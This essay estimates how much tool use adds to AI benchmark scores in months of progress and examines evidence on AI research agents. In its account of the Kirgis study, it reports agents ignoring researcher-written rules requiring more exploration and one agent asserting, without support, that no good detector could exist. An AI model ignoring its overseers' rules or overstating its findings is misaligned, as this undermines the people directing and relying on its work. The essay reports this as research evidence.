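When OpenAI released o3, it said it had increased both the compute for reinforcement learning and the amount of reasoning per answer by another order of magnitude. Without tools, o3 scored 11.2 points more than o1 on Humanity's Last Exam, and tools added another 4.6. If the tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute produced all 11.2 points, adding tools was equivalent to multiplying that compute by 10^(4.6/11.2), or about 2.6. If it produced only half of them, adding tools was equivalent to multiplying it by about 6.6. These figures aren't comparable with Toolformer's 20, because reinforcement learning is only one part of a model's training, but both suggest that tools are a useful improvement and fall well short of starting a new era.

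### Converting the gain into months

Time is a more natural unit for a forecast, and the calculation needs only test scores:

months of progress = tool gain / monthly rise in scores without tools

On the exam by Phan and colleagues, scores without tools rose from 20.3 percent for o3 to 56.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview a year later, or about 3 points a month. At that rate, the 4.6 points that o3 gained from tools equal about 1.5 months of progress, and the 7.9 points that Mythos Preview gained equal about 2.6 months.

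Even with critics and rewriters, the system that Chai and colleagues built around DeepSeek-R1 gained only 14.4 points, equivalent to a little under five months of progress. Attributing the whole 17.5-point jump in OpenAI's launch table to tools would give an estimate of nearly six months, about four times the figure for o3.

The calculation assumes that scores rose at a constant rate, which they did not. The scores also came from different companies. The next table repeats the conversion with other rates, all from the pairs of scores in the section on models with and without tools.

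| Scores used for the monthly rate | Points a month | o3's gain, in months | GPT-5.4's gain, in months | Mythos Preview's gain, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best scores, April 2025 to April 2026 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Best scores, April 2025 to February 2026 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 5.1 | 3.3 |
| Best scores, February to April 2026 | 6.2 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI's scores only, April 2025 to March 2026 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 6.9 | 4.5 |

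The result depends heavily on the rate chosen. GPT-5.4's gain from tools equals two months of progress at the pace of early 2026, when Mythos Preview appeared, and nearly seven at the pace of OpenAI's own models. The second figure is more relevant to a company deciding whether to improve its tools or wait for its next model. The conversion is too rough to quote to a decimal place, but every figure in the table is a matter of months, well short of a year.

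Points may also get harder to gain as a score approaches 100 percent. Comparing odds (right answers divided by wrong ones) partly corrects for this. Tools raised o3's odds from 0.25 to 0.33, a factor of 1.3, and Mythos Preview's from 1.31 to 1.83, a factor of 1.4. Without tools, the best odds rose about fivefold in the year between the two models, or about 15 percent a month. At that rate, o3's gain from tools equals 1.9 months of progress without them, and Mythos Preview's equals 2.4 months, so the correction changes little.

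The ceiling matters more for anyone extrapolating the trend. Scores with tools rose from 24.9 to 64.7 percent over the same year. Extending that rise in a straight line for another six months would have predicted about 85 percent by October 2026, but the highest score on the tracker LLM Reference that month was 70.0. The tracker may lack some strong models, and part of the answer key may be wrong.

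### Why the conversion fails on BrowseComp

The method doesn't work on BrowseComp, the test of hard-to-find facts. In the version with a fixed set of documents, GPT-5 scored 26.2 percent without search and 70.1 percent with the better search tool, a gain of 43.9 points. Converting that gain to months requires knowing how fast scores without search were rising.

GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, scored 3.9 percent without search. GPT-5 followed four months later. Scores rose 5.6 points a month between those two models, and at that rate the gain is worth about eight months of progress. But o3, also released in April 2025, scored 19.5 percent. Measured from o3, the rate is 1.7 points a month and the same gain is worth 26 months.

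Neither figure means much, because a model without search has to answer from memory, and it can't work out the cast of an obscure television series by reasoning better. Epoch AI gave few estimates for agents for the same reason. If no model could do a task without tools, however much compute was used to train it, there is nothing to compare the agent with.

Epoch AI suggested comparing one agent with another instead. On BrowseComp, the top single-agent score rose from 51.5 percent for deep research to about 84 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, or 2.7 points a month. Replacing the basic search tool with the better one raised GPT-5's score by 14.2 points, which at that rate would equal about five months of progress. This estimate is rough because the two results come from different versions of the test, but it is a sensible way to measure how much a better search tool helps an agent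 that already has one.

### A single step or a recurring gain

Connecting a model to the web for the first time gives a one-time gain that raises all later scores in a forecast by a fixed amount, so each score arrives two or three months earlier. For progress to speed up, the gap between scores with and without tools has to keep widening.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the gap between scores with and without tools was 4.6 points for o3 in April 2025. It averaged 10.8 points for the three models from February and March 2026, and 8.5 for the four from April 2026. The gap appears to have grown after 2025, but this is uncertain because only one of the models is from that year. There is no sign of further growth among the 2026 models.

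Most of the rise in scores with tools came from the models themselves. The rest came from a wider gap between scores with and without tools, and its share depends on which later model is compared with o3. From o3 to Mythos Preview, scores rose by 39.8 points with tools and 36.5 without, so the wider gap accounts for 3.3 points, or 8 percent of the rise with tools. From o3 to Claude Opus 4.6, scores with tools rose by 28.2 points, and the wider gap accounts for 8.5 of them, or 30 percent.

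If the gain from tools equals only a few months of progress, a later model without tools should soon overtake an earlier one with them. Mythos Preview without tools overtook Opus 4.6 with tools in two months, when an average rate of 3 points a month would predict four. Ordinary successors took longer. GPT-5.5, released a month after GPT-5.4, apparently scored 41.4 percent without tools, far below GPT-5.4's 52.1 percent with them.

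Some additions are more likely than others to keep helping. Epoch AI expected techniques such as taking the most common of several answers to be "one time gains", because there may not be a much better way to choose an answer. It thought tools had more room to improve, since models could learn to use more tools and get more practice with them. Larger models also tended to benefit more, and the smallest versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools.

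The image-cropping tool described earlier fits that expectation, because Opus 4.6 gained more from it than Opus 4.5 did. But such gains recur only if developers keep training better models, so they give little support to the idea that attaching tools to existing models could bring years of progress.

### Counting the same gain twice

Many current forecasts already account for tools, although the argument for shorter timelines also assumes that they don't. METR's best-known chart plots the length of tasks that AI systems can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a person would need. METR tests the models as agents that can run commands on a computer, so each new point already reflects the model, its training in tool use and its scaffold.

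A trend like that already includes the gains from tools, so a forecaster who extends it by a year and then moves the predicted date three months earlier because of those gains counts them twice. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, Mythos Preview scored 56.8 percent without tools and 64.7 percent with them. The 7.9 points for tools should be added only to the first score, because the second already includes them.

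Mixing scores with and without tools is a less obvious version of the same mistake. From o3 without tools to Mythos Preview with them, the score rose by 44.4 points, or 3.7 points a month. The rate is 3.0 if neither model has tools and 3.3 if both do. Extending the mixed trend assumes that the one-time gain from adding tools will recur every year.

Trends that cover several years can contain the same error if models gained tools partway through. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a report from April 2026 that found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, "driven by reasoning models". Developers taught many of those models to use tools during the same period, as OpenAI did with o3. If some of the acceleration came from the initial gain from adding tools, extending the trend since then would overestimate future progress.

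Forecasts that add up separate causes of progress, as Aschenbrenner's does, need an allowance for tools. But this allowance counts the same gains twice if another part of the forecast already includes them. For example, an estimate of algorithmic efficiency may include them if it is based on models that used tools.

A defender of shorter timelines can reply that past trends reflect only the tools available at the time. An agent that gains access to a company's private files, laboratory equipment or a memory lasting for months may be able to do things that no earlier data point reflects. Goemans (2026) calls improvements that don't come from advances in the base model "non-model gains", and warns that regulating models becomes a less effective way to govern AI as these gains account for more of its progress. If their share is growing, a forecast based on training compute alone will underestimate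 progress by more each year.

This is a good reason to watch for new tools, but not enough to justify adjusting every trend upward. Code interpreters, browsers and image tools were all introduced in the past few years, and the trend already includes the boost from each. New tools will push results above the trend only if they arrive more often or help more than earlier ones did. The exam scores don't show this happening in 2026, though a short-answer exam would probably not capture most of the benefit of laboratory access.

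### From finding information to doing research

Predictions of the fastest AI progress depend on AI systems improving AI. Higher scores are evidence that research agents can contribute to that only if they reflect an ability to do research, which involves more than finding and summarising what other people have written.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that AI systems do much better on science questions than on research tasks, as reported in R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*. The best models scored 93 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 81.2 percent for human experts. But on PaperArena, which tests work with scientific papers, the best multi-agent system scored 38.8 percent, compared with 83.5 percent for experts with doctorates. On a test of replicating astrophysics papers, the best systems scored below 20 percent.

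In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents directly on original research. They gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents had never seen the papers and couldn't have copied the findings, which were not online. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

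One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table has changed so much that a model's predictions may no longer be reliable. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, web access and a separate budget for running experiments on graphics processors.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the scaffold, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Most of the collaborators the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The literature reviews impressed the original researchers, who noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

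They still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets and then dropped them. In the persona project, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. In the other project, the agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours. It then claimed that no good detector of the kind it was looking for could exist, which one of the original researchers called "a huge leap".

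More time or money would probably not have helped, because both agents finished with over half of their budget for model use unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, and the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again.

The agents already had nearly every tool a researcher at a desk would use, but they lacked the judgement to see that an experiment was too weak and design a better one. Attempts to fix this from outside the model had little success. Kirgis and colleagues wrote rules requiring more exploration, which the agents ignored, and asked another model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the scaffold. Pilot runs without extended reasoning had gone even worse, which fits the view that reasoning matters more than access to tools.

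A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, ended much the same way. That agent did find a suitable real dataset, but it used up its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving little to test its best idea properly.

Two research questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They also point out that a company could speed up AI development without automating open-ended research, if most of the work consists of improving a known measure. Both models now have more capable successors, so the result describes agents in mid-2026 and doesn't establish a limit on what they can do.

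### OpenAI's figures for its own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) provides evidence from real work inside the company. It announced that OpenAI had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. However, of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully over the previous six months, more than half had needed at least one human intervention. People still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

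OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update published in November, estimates how often agents succeed on their own. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. The estimates are based on requests from OpenAI's staff, and outsiders can't check them.

The averages also combine tasks with very different success rates. Agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 percent of those that involved launching one and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A change in the mix of tasks could therefore raise the average without any improvement in the agents. If researchers delegated only monitoring and this last kind of coding, and monitoring grew from 20 to 60 percent of the total,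 the overall success rate would rise from about 36 to 57 percent. That is nearly as large an increase as the one OpenAI reported.

OpenAI acknowledges that the mix may have changed, according to the Russian technology site ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Such a change could also make the averages understate how much the agents have improved, since the company said in September that its researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks more often.

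When agents speed up some of the tasks in a project, the whole project speeds up by less. If agents made half of a research project ten times faster and left the other half unchanged, the project would take 55 percent of its former time, and progress would be about 1.8 times as fast. However fast agents became at their half, progress could never be more than twice as fast. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottleneck, and computing power may become another.

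The effect on finished models looks modest so far. OpenAI's agents worked about 11 times as many hours per researcher in October as they had earlier in the year. Yet OpenAI's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, compared with Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. Even this 17 percent difference may come from the two versions of the index or from more computing power. Any effect is also likely to be delayed, because models released in autumn 2026 came partly from research done before agents were heavily used. OpenAI's researchers still credited most of the main ideas behind those models to people, although some who worked on the latest one said they had developed ideas together with Codex.

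In November 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used the in-house data from OpenAI and Google to criticise forecasts based on METR's chart. He argues that benchmarks favour tasks with a clear right answer and so overstate what agents can do in messier work. He estimates that the length of task OpenAI's agents can complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. The changing mix of tasks also weakens this comparison. But if he is right, forecasters who extend METR's trend should consider lowering their forecasts to account for real conditions before they consider raising them to account for tools.

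### Results that would favour each view

Several observations could show which side is right about speed:

- **A frozen model with new tools.** Researchers could keep one open model, such as DeepSeek-R1-0528, and give it the newest tools and scaffolds each year. (OpenAI's o3 would be a poor choice, because the company has removed it from ChatGPT and is phasing it out for developers.) If the old model's score kept rising by several months' worth of progress every year, cheap additions would be a lasting source of progress. A single jump followed by little change would mean that the gain was a one-time step.
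- **Forecasts made before a new tool arrives.** A forecaster could extend a trend in scores with tools and publish the prediction. If results after each major new tool repeatedly came in above the line, forecasts would need an extra allowance. If they stayed on it, the trend had already included such gains.
- **Original research with one part changed.** Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models and better scaffolds. If Opus 4.8 wrote an acceptable paper once it had a better scaffold, the ability was there and the earlier tools had failed to bring it out. If only newer models succeeded in the same scaffold, stronger reasoning and training would deserve the credit. Continued rejections alongside rising exam scores would favour the sceptics.
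- **A fixed set of research tasks.** OpenAI could save a sample of the requests its researchers made in March 2026 and rerun them with each new agent. A higher success rate on the same tasks would be much better evidence of improvement than an average over whatever people chose to delegate that month. To show that the agents were speeding up AI progress, the company would also need to see its models improve faster than growth in computing power can explain.
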